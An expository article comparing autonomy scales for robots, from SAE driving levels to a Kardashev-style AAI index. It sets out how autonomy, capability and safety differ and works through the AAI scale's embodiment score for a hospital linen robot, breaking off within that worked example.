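# Autonomy scales for physical robots and the evidence needed to deploy them safely

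## Autonomy, capability and safety in robots

An autonomy scale is an ordered set of levels or scores that ranks machines by how much they do without a person. The most familiar one grades cars from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full automation). In the last few years, researchers have written many more for AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that carry out tasks such as fixing code or filling in web forms. Robots increasingly run on the same kind of model, so people may want to grade them on the same scales. To learn anything useful from such a grade, a factory or hospital would have to distinguish between autonomy, capability and safety, which people often conflate in everyday speech.

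### Three properties that come apart

Autonomy is the extent to which a system does its task without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly defines a software agent's autonomy as the extent to which developers *design* it to work without its user. On this account, autonomy is the developer's choice and need not rise as models improve. Most robotics research also treats autonomy as a matter of how little people are involved. For *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) read 500 papers and found 235 that stated or implied a definition. Of these, 178 defined autonomy by how little a human operator does while the robot runs. Another 238 papers used "autonomous" as a label without further explanation.

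Some definitions of autonomy are stricter. The robotics vocabulary of the international standards body ISO (2021) defines it as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", so a machine that senses nothing would hardly qualify. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) adds adaptation to a changing environment, and contrasts this with automation in surroundings so controlled that nothing in them needs interpreting. This distinction has some merit, but coping with change is a skill, and if it counts towards autonomy, a single score can rise for two unrelated reasons. It fits better under capability, which is how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. Feng and colleagues tie the capability of software agents to benchmark results. A robot's capability also includes which objects it can grasp, how precisely and how fast.

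The standard definition of safety, from ISO/IEC Guide 51, is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", as quoted in *Risk and Safety*, a guide by the sensor maker Keyence. Warren Forensics explains that ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery safety, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. In Keyence's example, a lion alone is a hazard, and the risk begins when a person is there too. A robot's safety therefore depends on where it is used and who is around it, so it can't be listed as a specification of the robot alone. The definition also doesn't set how much risk is tolerable, so someone has to decide that.

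A robot arm that welds car bodies behind a fence may run a whole shift without help, so its autonomy is high, but it makes no decisions. Its program fixes every movement in advance, so if a body arrives ten centimetres out of place, the arm welds the wrong spot. Most of the arm's safety comes from the fence.

A robot that folds laundry well is highly capable, but it has low autonomy if its owner requires an operator to watch every run and approve each new kind of garment. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) compare this to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs approval before starting. They therefore grade what an agent can do separately from what its organisation allows it to do.

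In a small flat, a kitchen robot that halts whenever anyone comes within three metres will rarely hurt anyone, but it will stop so often that it washes very few dishes.

In practice, people measure autonomy and capability together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The robotics literature has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy raised people's trust in a robot and another in which it lowered trust. They suspect that both findings are right, because one study appears to have measured human intervention and the other the robot's cognitive abilities.

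### Software agents and robots

A digital agent is an AI system that acts only through software, such as code, browsers and programming interfaces. An embodied agent acts through a robot's motors, on physical objects and near people. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place embodied systems in the overlap between two older categories: classical robots, which mostly lack reasoning, and AI agents, which mostly lack bodies.

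A digital agent can do serious damage, but its actions in software are often reversible. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, which a developer can reverse, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process, which nobody can reverse. Robots' actions are mostly irreversible too. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table, where no command could undo the resulting damage.

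Timing also differs between simulation and the real world. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at Galbot had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generate a robot's movements directly as numbers. Thirty seconds of locomotion took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The team paused the simulated physics during every call, which is impossible with a physical robot.

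### Three kinds of robot

A draft revision of ISO's robotics vocabulary classifies robots by mechanical structure, as manipulators, mobile platforms or wearable robots, and by intended purpose, as industrial, service or medical robots (ISO, 2025). The same machine can therefore be an industrial robot in a warehouse and a service robot in a hospital. Three kinds of robot matter most here, and they differ in where they work, who is near them and how much energy they carry. A mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so energy rises with the square of speed but only in proportion to mass.

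An industrial arm is a fixed, multi-joint robot that welds, loads or stacks in a factory. Traditionally, a fence with a gate keeps people away during normal running, and they enter to maintain the arm or clear a jam. The moving arm can have a lot of kinetic energy. If the moving parts and the load together weigh 200 kilograms and travel at 2 metres per second, they have 400 joules, compared with 4 joules at a tenth of that speed. The tool may add other dangers, such as welding current or a blade.

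A mobile manipulator is one or two robotic arms on a base that moves on wheels or legs. It works in warehouses, factories and hospital corridors, and a few companies want it in homes. It crosses the paths of workers and visitors, and fencing it in removes much of the benefit of its mobility. Some operators still use fences. A Wall Street Journal report in Mint describes Agility's humanoid robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory.

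A legged robot can release far more energy by falling over than it carries while walking. According to the same report, some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds, and a model from the German firm Neura weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms). At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, an 80-kilogram robot carries about 78 joules of kinetic energy. If it topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases roughly 630 joules. The risk of such a fall is one reason why cutting the power does not always make a robot safe. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, avoids the problem by using a wheeled base with the battery and electronics low down.

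A service robot works for people outside industrial production, in homes, hospitals or shops. ISO's examples range from grooming and cooking to inspection and surveillance. The people nearby are patients, customers and children, most of whom have had no training and some of whom cannot get out of the way. Makers tend to keep the robots' energy low. Cobot's wheeled robots, which push carts in hospitals, move at walking speed and have a limited grip. "We don't need to impart a lot of energy into this space," its founder Brad Porter told the Journal. Low energy helps, but a robot carrying hot soup could still injure a frail patient.

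### How a robot runs

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup. Cameras capture images of the table, and sensors measure the angle of each joint. The software estimates the cup's position from the images. It then chooses a pose (a position and an orientation) for the gripper and calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper in that pose, a calculation called inverse kinematics. Next, it plans a trajectory, which is a path with times attached. For example, the elbow should be at 40 degrees after half a second.

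A control loop carries the plan out. Many times a second, often several hundred, it compares the angle that the plan calls for with the angle that the sensor measures, and sets the motor according to the gap. In its simplest form,

$$u = k\,(\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta_{\text{measured}})$$

where $u$ is the command to the motor and $k$ is a constant that the engineer tunes. If the elbow should be at 40 degrees and the sensor reads 38, the motor pushes; as the gap closes, it pushes less. Real controllers add terms for speed and for the weight of the arm. The motors turn electrical power into motion, the joints move, and the sensors read again.

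The planning layer may run once a second or less often, while the control loop runs hundreds of times faster. The loop has no information about objects such as cups, so it will drive the arm along a bad trajectory as accurately as along a good one.

### Programmed and learned control

A programmed robot follows steps that a person has written. ISO calls these steps the task program, a set of motion instructions that defines the robot's specific task. A programmer can type the program or guide the arm by hand through the positions while the controller stores them. Some programs use sensors to adjust a motion or a force, but a person also wrote the rules for those adjustments. An engineer who reads the program can work out where the arm will go.

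Kim and colleagues illustrate the alternative with two versions of a navigating robot. One receives the instructions "forward 1m, turn left, forward 1m". The other receives only "navigate to goal" and works out the route while operating. They call this difference non-deterministic autonomy, the degree to which nobody has specified the robot's behaviour beforehand, and admit that how to measure it is unclear.

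A learned policy goes further. It is a mathematical function from what the robot observes to what the robot does, and training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets its internal numbers. The leading type is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. As Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain, developers start from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further to output robot actions. The result is a conditional probability,

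$$\pi(A \mid o) \quad \text{with} \quad A = (a_1, \dots, a_H)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes at a given moment: camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and its joint readings. $A$ is a chunk of the next $H$ actions. The policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to possible chunks, and the robot executes one of them.

The VLA $\pi_0$ has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its developers trained it on about 10,000 hours of robot data. It computes a chunk of commands in 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card and can issue up to 50 commands a second. Chunks keep the motion smooth but delay the robot's response to people nearby. The robot acts on an image from before the chunk began, so a hand that enters the scene midway doesn't affect the policy's output until the next chunk. The VLA mostly replaces the planning, and an ordinary controller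 below it usually still turns its commands into joint motion.

Developers also use general-purpose language models to control robots. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry to a simulated household-robot competition, assigns 14 tasks to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra. The agent could solve some tasks that the team's vision-language-action model (VLA) could not.

The Journal report calls traditional industrial robots "deterministic" and humanoids that run on AI "probabilistic". The contrast is a little loose, because a neural network given the same input and random seed will normally produce the same output. In practice, though, nobody can tell what the network will do by reading its parameters. None of the 3.3 billion parameters in $\pi_0$ corresponds to "hold the cup by its handle" or "keep away from faces", so engineers have to run the policy many times and record what it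 does.

Control barrier functions, which Perlo and colleagues list among techniques for formally verifying robot behaviour, are a partial exception. They are mathematical conditions that keep a system inside a permitted set of states. An engineer can put such a limit around a learned policy and check the limit by analysis. This can bound the arm's speed or reach, but it cannot show that the robot will pick up the right cup.

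A test result holds only for the conditions of the test. Kadam and Parsa review two studies that altered a standard set of simulated tasks. In one, $\pi_0$ and another VLA, OpenVLA, fell from above 90% to 0% when the experimenters moved the objects slightly. A newer model, $\pi_{0.5}$, still scored 38% on one group of tasks. In the other study, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting position cut success from about 95% to under 30%. The original scores alone gave no indication of these drops. Because the tests were simulated and the models are not the newest, the exact figures may not apply to a current physical robot.

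For this reason, a test result needs a stated operating domain, meaning the tasks, objects, places, people and conditions for which somebody has approved the robot. The car industry uses a similar concept. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) notes that the levels of driving automation depend partly on an "operational design domain", the bounded environment in which the automation is meant to work. The fence and the clamps that hold the car body physically enforce the welding arm's domain, but a mobile manipulator can roll out of its domain through an open door.

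### The decision at issue

Plant managers, hospital administrators and regulators have to use all this to decide whether a given robot may do a given task at a given site with a given amount of supervision. One such decision is whether a two-armed robot on wheels may move linen on a particular hospital ward between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., with one remote operator watching five such robots.

Zheng and colleagues offer a procedure for deciding how much autonomy to give a software agent. An organisation first assesses what the agent can do, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. It then considers the possible harm, how reversible the actions are and who is accountable for them, and lowers the permitted autonomy until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at the lowest level, it does not deploy the agent. The order of steps suits robots well, but the lowest level suits them less because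 it assumes that the person who started the action can correct any error directly, and a person cannot do so when an 80-kilogram machine is already falling.

A deployment case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given robot is acceptably safe and useful for a given task and site. It is written so that other people can check it. In ISO's vocabulary, verification is objective evidence that a machine meets its requirements, and validation is objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A deployment case needs both, because an argument that holds for carrying linen at night may not hold for carrying hot soup at noon, even with the same robot, software and level on an autonomy scale.

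## What autonomy scales count

A vendor may offer a hospital a "Level 4" robot to carry linen at night, but the hospital can't use that number until it knows what the scale counts. On one published scale, Level 4 means a person has to step in only for certain approvals. On another, it means the robot can bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. On a third, it means the robot can feel for a phone in a pocket.

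### The person's share of the work

One of the oldest scales comes from a 1978 study of remotely controlled seabed robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT. It lists ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1, the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 5, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it carries out the action unless the person stops it in time. At level 10, it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

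From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ only in what it reports to the person afterwards. These reports matter to a supervisor on a ship, who has to know what the robot has done, but much less to a bystander, because they don't reduce the force of a collision.

The ten levels also describe only a single decision, but a robot makes many. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine could then rate high on gathering and analysing information but low on choosing an action.

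In 2014, Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers wrote a scale specifically for human-robot interaction. It has ten levels, from manual work to full autonomy, based on who senses, who plans and who acts. The second level is remote control. The fourth is "batch processing", in which a person makes the plan and the robot carries it out. The seventh is "shared control with robot initiative", in which the robot does the whole task but can ask a person for help if it has difficulty.

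Feng and colleagues grade software agents by the role left to the user. To show that this role is a design choice, they keep the model, its tools and the request the same (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) and change only the role:

- Level 1, operator: the user runs the research, and the agent offers help such as search queries.
- Level 2, collaborator: both work from a shared plan, and the user can take over at any time.
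- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice. The user can comment or pause the work but may have no way of taking it over.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- Level 5, observer: the user can watch and, if necessary, switch the agent off.

The example shows how a developer can hold back a capable agent, and Feng and colleagues add that a weak one can run alone if its task is simple and well defined. With robots, though, a developer can always add a person to the loop, but removing the person works only if the robot can do the task reliably. If it drops every third cup, someone will have to pick up the cups, whatever role the designer intended that person to have.

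A second difficulty is that the scale defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI system. On a hospital ward, a nurse may request linen, a remote operator may watch the robot, and a patient may meet it in the corridor. Read literally, the scale grades only the nurse's role, so the robot could reach Level 5 while the remote operator steers it by hand. Chojecki's Autonomous AI (AAI) scale of November 2025 also starts from software agents but has an annex for robots.

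### Who takes over when the system fails

The engineering body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation in its document J3016. The levels depend on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who deals with a failure. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system also handles failures, by reaching what J3016 calls a "minimal risk condition", such as being parked at the roadside. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

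Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 therefore removes the need for a person who is ready to take over, but it doesn't necessarily make the car drive better. Knowing whether such a person is needed helps an operator plan a night shift.

J3016 also distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, a person drives the vehicle from elsewhere, so the driving does not count toward the vehicle's level of automation. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a vehicle facing a situation it cannot resolve, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. This assistance does not lower its level. The same distinction would help with robots, whose makers may describe both arrangements as "human in the loop".

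The driving levels apply only partly to robots, because a car has one task and a fairly standard way to abandon it, while a robot may carry, inspect, assemble or assist, among trained workers or among patients. Arm, the British chip designer, cites the car levels as a precedent for its own robot scale. But its chief architect, Richard Grisenthwaite, concedes in a manifesto reproduced in GamesBeat's *Robotics Capability Framework* (2026) that robotics has "no single dominant operating domain".

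### How hard the job is

Two robots that work without help, one crossing an empty car park and the other a collapsed building, would get the same score on a scale of human involvement. In the 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to separate such cases with the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework. Its three axes are how independent the robot is of people, how complex its mission is, and how difficult its environment is.

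The extra axes make the scale measure capability again. That is defensible if users keep the three scores separate, since readers can then see when a robot scored well because its surroundings were easy. Combining the scores into one level hides this and requires someone to decide how much weight to give each axis.

### Skill and commercial readiness

More recent scales for robots often rank what the machine can do. Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, give five levels:

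- Level 0: scripted motion.
- Level 1: finding and picking up varied items from a fixed position.
- Level 2: moving through the open world.
- Level 3: basic manual jobs, such as kitchen and laundry work.
- Level 4: delicate tasks that depend on force, such as driving a screw without crossing the thread.

They base the boundaries between levels on commercial viability, so a robot must first be reliable and then fast enough to justify its cost. In July 2025, they described Level 3 as being in early pilots and Level 4 as being in research.

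Despite the title, these levels take little account of how much people are involved. A representative of the robot maker FANUC told Knuhtsen and colleagues about a factory in Japan where robots build another robot every 80 seconds. The analysts place such "dark factories", which run without lights because nobody works in them, at Level 0 because the robots follow a fixed program in surroundings built for them. A scale based on how little people are involved would put such a factory near the top.

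The order of the levels is also debatable. A legged robot that photographs pipes at a refinery belongs at Level 2, above an arm that sorts jumbled parcels at Level 1, even if the legged robot cannot pick up anything. Walking and grasping are different skills, and it isn't obvious that either should rank above the other.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, wrote *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) for people who draft laws. The paper classifies a robot's body separately from its level of autonomy. It defines a motion as a single physical movement, an action as a sequence of motions, such as picking something up, and a task as a sequence of actions, such as stocking a shelf. In a non-autonomous system, a person plans both the motions and the actions. A low-autonomy system plans its own motions, but people specify the possible sequences of actions in advance.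 A high-autonomy system also plans the actions. For example, when told to load the dishwasher, it works out which items to pick up and where they go.

FAI attaches the level to the control software, because the same body can run different programs. A legislator can therefore regulate the software, any hardware able to run it, or both together. The division is clear, but it depends on who plans, not on supervision. A dishwasher-loading robot stays in the high-autonomy class even if its owner must approve every plate.

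Arm's scale, the newest of the three, is meant to connect levels of robot behaviour with requirements for memory, power and computing. Arm sells processor designs, and Henry, in *Arm brings the ecosystem together to build and define the next phase*, cites the company's estimate that the computing market for robots and other physical machines will be worth $200 billion a year in the 2030s. Arm therefore gains if buyers come to see robots that need more computing as more advanced, though this commercial motive doesn't make the levels wrong.

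*Roboty dostały skalę od 0 do 5* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, explains the six levels with examples. An RL0 (reactive) robot follows fixed rules, as a classic industrial arm does. An RL1 (deliberative) robot can also plan within a set task. An RL2 (adaptive) robot detects that a grasp has failed or a route is blocked and changes what it does. An RL3 (contextual) robot must understand the situation. For example, a warehouse robot that finds a box in its path recognises that it dropped the box itself and picks it up. An RL4 (cognitive) robot handles several goals at once, for example getting a workstation ready for the next order. An RL5 (self-improving) robot learns from experience, for instance that a certain grip lets irregular boxes slip.

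Arm's levels rank how sophisticated a robot's behaviour is. Arm describes supervision alongside the level, in a profile that also covers perception, manipulation, security and other areas, so a robot could be strong in planning and weak in manipulation. RL5 is a questionable top level for anyone who has to approve a robot, because a robot that changes its own strategies may no longer behave as it did in its tests.

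In August 2026, a draft Chinese national guide listed a method for grading humanoids' capabilities among the standards to be developed, as Zhou of the news agency Xinhua reported in *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (2026). China's first six national standards for humanoids came out that autumn and take effect on 1 April 2027, but their reported requirements are thresholds for particular functions. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a robot must succeed in at least 90% of one-armed grasps of rigid objects and 85% of grasps of soft or fragile ones. It must also update its reading of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. The recommended top speed near people is 0.5 metres per second. E Lei, head of standards at the Beijing humanoid robot innovation centre, which led the drafting of the part on motion control, describes the figures as a minimum standard.

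In November 2026, the industry ministry issued five more standards, which cover subjects including how to evaluate intelligence, the finance site CNFOL reported in *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026). That is closer to grading, although an evaluation method does not by itself sort robots into levels. The thresholds for grasping and speed concern capability and safety. A humanoid could meet the grasping requirement under remote control if the test allowed it.

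### Three robots compared

A fenced welding arm runs a fixed program alone all night. A picking robot in a warehouse uses a camera to find parcels in a bin. When it fails to grasp one, it stops and messages a person, who marks a better grasp point on the image, and the robot continues. A humanoid folds towels in a flat while an operator in another city controls every movement.

J3016 applies only to road vehicles, so its row in the table is an analogy. The other placements apply each scale's definitions, mostly to cases its authors did not grade.

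| Scale | What it counts | Fenced arm | Picking robot | Remote-controlled humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | User's role | 5 | 3 or 4 | 1 |
| Beer, Fisk and Rogers (ten levels) | Who senses, plans and acts | 4th | 7th | 2nd |
| SAE J3016 (0 to 5) | Who drives and who handles failure | 2 at most | 4 | 0 |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues (0 to 4) | Skill | 0 | 1 | 3, judged by the work done |
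| FAI (three classes) | Who plans | Non-autonomous | Low-autonomy | Non-autonomous |

The arm ranks first on Feng and colleagues' scale and last on Knuhtsen and colleagues', and the humanoid's rankings are the reverse. The humanoid's Level 3 rating is generous, because the operator does the seeing and deciding, and a strict reader would refuse to grade the robot's skill at all. Even with the humanoid excluded, the arm and the picking robot rank in opposite orders on the two scales.

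Even the two scales that count the human's role disagree about the arm. Feng and colleagues define roles by the human's involvement while the system works, and the arm needs nobody then. Beer and colleagues consider who made the plan, and a programmer made all of it months earlier. The arm gets its J3016 level because it controls its own motion but does not look out for obstacles. In a Level 2 car, a driver watches for them, but here a fence makes that unnecessary. The picking robot is at Level 4 because it stops safely on its own, and the person who marks the grasp point counts as giving remote assistance.

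FAI puts the arm and the humanoid in the same class. This is consistent, since people plan everything in both cases. But a safety inspector would treat the two machines very differently, because the arm's safety depends on its fence, while the humanoid's depends on a network connection and the attention of an operator who sees the room through cameras.

### Whether to use levels at all

The swaps in the table come from comparing different scales, but a single scale that combines several measurements has the same trouble internally. Suppose an engineer scores each robot from 0 to 10 on the three ALFUS axes, human independence $H$, mission complexity $M$ and environmental difficulty $E$, and combines them as

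$$S = w_H H + w_M M + w_E E, \qquad w_H + w_M + w_E = 1$$

where the weights $w$ express how much each axis matters. Take some invented scores, in the order $(H, M, E)$: $(9, 2, 1)$ for the arm, $(7, 3, 2)$ for the picking robot and $(0, 6, 6)$ for the humanoid. With equal weights, all three robots score exactly 4. If human independence gets half the weight and the other axes a quarter each, the arm scores 5.25, the picking robot 4.75 and the humanoid 3. If environmental difficulty gets the half instead, the scores are 3.25, 3.5 and 4.5, and the order is reversed.

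More testing of the robots would not settle which ranking is right, because the weights depend on what someone cares about. The ranking is independent of the weights only when one robot scores at least as high as the other on every axis, which is rare for robots built for different jobs.

Critics have other objections to levels of autonomy. In 2012, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning them in the design of military systems. It argued that they direct attention to the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator work together. A year later, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues listed the idea that such levels are useful among their "seven deadly myths" of autonomous systems. A robot's level can also change within minutes, for example when an operator takes control to free a stuck drawer and then returns control to the robot.

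Levels usually don't include failure rates either. Two robots that can notice a failed grasp and try another might both qualify as RL2, even if one recovers from 99 failures in 100 and the other from 30. Arm says that its framework does not standardise performance, so the level alone would not distinguish them. On the same page, Jan Schneider-Kraus of Bosch Robotics complains that people often use the same words for a robot that does well in a demonstration and one that runs in a plant every day.

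Schneider-Kraus nevertheless supports the framework, saying that a common way to describe capability and operating context would let project discussions start with requirements instead of vocabulary. Grisenthwaite argues, in the manifesto that GamesBeat reproduced, that without common terms customers cannot easily compare machines or write requirements, and insurers struggle to assess their exposure. He adds that if nobody agrees on terms now, the confusion may become a lasting part of the market. Legislators need common terms even more urgently, because a statute must state which machines it covers. FAI warns them against defining that coverage with "humanoid", which is too specific, or "service robot", which covers almost anything.

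Shared definitions are needed, but they don't have to form a single scale. A level is useful shorthand when it measures one thing and the decision depends on that thing. A fleet operator can use J3016's Levels 3 and 4 to determine whether someone must be ready to take over, and a court can use FAI's classes to determine whether software chose the robot's actions. The hospital couldn't use either to find out how often its linen robot gets stuck.

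Arm proposes publishing a profile next to the level, so that nobody reduces a robot to "a single marketing label". The profile keeps the information that a single number leaves out, but buyers may not see it, because an advertisement has room for "RL4" but not for a profile with a dozen entries.

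## One scale adapted for robots, worked through

The AAI scale in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) gives a system both a profile and a single label. It scores the system on ten axes, combines the scores into one index and assigns a level from AAI-0 to AAI-5. The paper's annex covers mobile manipulators, industrial arms and service robots.

The paper is a theoretical preprint by a single author and tests no real system. Its only results come from a simulation with invented numbers, and it describes a set of benchmark tasks without releasing them. It is still worth working through because it gives formulas and thresholds that anyone can apply to a robot's figures, while most scales give only descriptions.

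### Ten axes and one index

Each axis runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight. There are three sets of weights: a general default, one for software agents and one for robots.

| Axis | What it measures | Default | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (A) | Actions in a row without interruption | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generality (G) | Share of task families done to the required standard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
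| Planning (P) | Length of the chains of dependent steps it completes | 1 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| Memory (M) | Retention and retrieval of facts over days | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Tool economy (T) | Range of tools it can use, even when their interfaces change | 1 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| Self-revision (R) | Gains from changes it makes to itself | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sociality (S) | Gain from using several agents instead of one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
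| Embodiment (E) | Physical reliability, safety and agreement with simulation | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| World model (W) | Accuracy of the probabilities it states | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Economic throughput | Tasks per hour at the target quality, divided by hourly cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 10.25 | 10.95 |

The software annex gives embodiment a weight of zero, so a digital agent's index excludes physical reliability and injuries. Chojecki intends to share the missing 0.5 among planning, memory and tools, but adds 0.25 to each, for a total of 0.75.

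To score the autonomy axis, an evaluator counts the actions a system takes without interruption in each task, divides by a cap for that domain, limits the result to 1 and averages over the tasks. A long failure can therefore score higher than a quick success. With a cap of 50, a robot that puts a cup in the sink in ten actions without help gets 0.2 for that task, while one that fumbles for 50 actions and then drops the cup gets 1. Evaluators are also supposed to report the share of tasks completed without human intervention, which is much more relevant to a hospital.

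Before any axis enters the index, the evaluator rescales its raw figure $r$ between two anchors:

$$\phi(r) = \frac{r - L}{U - L}$$

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. The lower anchor $L$ is a strong baseline system, and the upper anchor $U$ is a target such as the performance of an expert team. The index is then a weighted geometric mean of the ten scores:

$$C = \left(\prod_x x^{w_x}\right)^{1/w_{\text{total}}}$$

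A geometric mean multiplies scores instead of adding them, so uneven scores give a lower result than even scores with the same ordinary average. Two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. If any axis with a positive weight scores zero, the index is zero.

The paper's illustration breaks this rule. It gives an invented "Agentic LLM" a self-revision score of 0.00 and an index of 0.40. Even if the score were just under 0.005 and had been rounded down, the formula would give only about 0.2. The 0.40 matches a plain average of the nine scores in that row. No finding depends on these numbers, but a reader who takes them as a guide will underestimate how much a low score reduces the index.

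Setting the index to zero whenever any one score is zero may be too harsh for robots. A robot that gains nothing from working with a second agent scores zero on sociality, so its index is zero. A robot whose owner forbids it to change its own software scores zero on self-revision, so its index is also zero, however well it does its job.

The index does not directly decide a system's level. Levels have gates, which are minimum conditions, and a system gets the highest level whose gates it passes. AAI-0 is fixed automation, AAI-1 is an agent built on a language model, and AAI-2 is "self-improving AI". AAI-3 is "baby AGI", AAI-4 is full artificial general intelligence and AAI-5 is superintelligence. From AAI-2 upwards, much depends on a coefficient $\kappa$, the rise in the index for each unit of resources the system spends:

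$$\kappa = \frac{dC}{dR_{\text{spent}}}$$

The levels therefore don't rank systems by autonomy. AAI-0 requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work, while the default for AAI-2 is 0.6, so the fenced welding arm could score higher than a system two levels above it.

Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 system eventually becomes superintelligent, assuming that every axis below its threshold keeps rising at some minimum rate as the system uses resources. For a robot, this means assuming that its physical reliability and safety will keep improving, which an engineer would want to see demonstrated.

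### The embodiment score

The embodiment axis matters most to anyone deciding whether to let a robot onto a ward. It combines a success rate, a safety score and a comparison with simulation.

The strict success rate, AR (for "actuation reliability"), is the share of real runs that meet the quality target without operator help:

$$AR = \frac{\text{successful real runs}}{\text{all real runs}}$$

A run that ends in a safety stop, or in which the robot leaves its permitted bounds, counts as a failure.

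The safety score, SS, starts at 1 and falls with the rate of incidents. Chojecki sorts incidents into four classes, each with a default weight:

- Near miss (0.25): a protective stop, which is an automatic halt at a safety limit, or a breach of a distance or force margin.
- Minor (1): contact, or property damage too small to report.
- Major (5): a reportable injury or significant damage.
- Critical (20): a severe injury, an uncontrolled hazard or a breach of standards.

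If $\nu$ is the number of incidents of a class per 100 hours of real running, then

$$SS = 1 - \min(1,\; 0.25\,\nu_{\text{near}} + \nu_{\text{minor}} + 5\,\nu_{\text{major}} + 20\,\nu_{\text{critical}})$$

One critical incident in the reporting period sets SS to zero regardless of the sum, so the weight of 20 never affects the result.

Sim-to-real agreement, S2R, compares the robot's success rate in simulation with its success rate on the same tasks in reality:

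$$S2R = 1 - |AR_{\text{sim}} - AR_{\text{real}}|$$

It rewards agreement alone, so a robot that fails equally often in both places scores 1. The raw embodiment score is the cube root of the product:

$$\hat{E} = (AR \times SS \times S2R)^{1/3}$$

The annex adds three measures that are not part of this formula. Recovery autonomy (RA) is the share of recoverable faults, such as a slipped grasp or a blocked camera view, that the robot clears by itself. Quality of control covers how smoothly and accurately the robot moves and how well it manages contact forces. Physical throughput is the number of tasks per hour at the target quality, adjusted for the cost of energy, wear, consumables and operators' time.

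### The gates for robots

The annex has robot gates for only three levels. Chojecki calls the numbers illustrative and expects evaluators to publish their own thresholds and weights before each round of tests.

| Condition | AAI-2 | AAI-3 | AAI-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment (E) | At least 0.60 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.90 |
| Recovery (RA) | At least 0.50 | At least 0.70 | At least 0.90 |
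| Sim-to-real agreement (S2R) | At least 0.60 on one task family | At least 0.80 on two task families | At least 0.90 |
| Incidents | At most one minor per 100 hours; no major or critical | On average, at least 50 hours between incidents of any kind | No major or critical in at least 500 hours |
| Adaptation | Keeps working for 14 days without human patches while loads, friction, lighting and firmware change | Adds a new tool, gripper or perception system and performs better because of it | Delivers whole projects in unfamiliar workcells at the cost of an expert team |
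| Other axes | None listed | Planning at least 0.70, world model at least 0.75 | None listed |

Control quality is supposed to act as a gate, but no level sets a threshold for it yet. Physical throughput has no threshold either, although AAI-4 has its condition on cost.

The incident condition for AAI-3 also counts a protective stop and a broken wrist as one incident each. Unlike the other two levels, AAI-3 has no explicit ban on major incidents. Elsewhere in the annex, a major incident counts as a failure "unless protocol allows", so the protection depends on who writes the protocol.

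### A worked example

Suppose a hospital tries out a mobile manipulator that carries linen. The robot makes 200 runs over 100 hours, and 180 succeed, so AR is 0.90. In simulation it succeeded every time, so S2R is also 0.90. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses the identity as the calibration, so the final score $E$ equals the raw score $\hat{E}$.

During the 100 hours, the robot makes one protective stop when a nurse steps out of a doorway. This near miss lowers SS to 0.75, and

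$$E = (0.90 \times 0.75 \times 0.90)^{1/3} \approx 0.85$$

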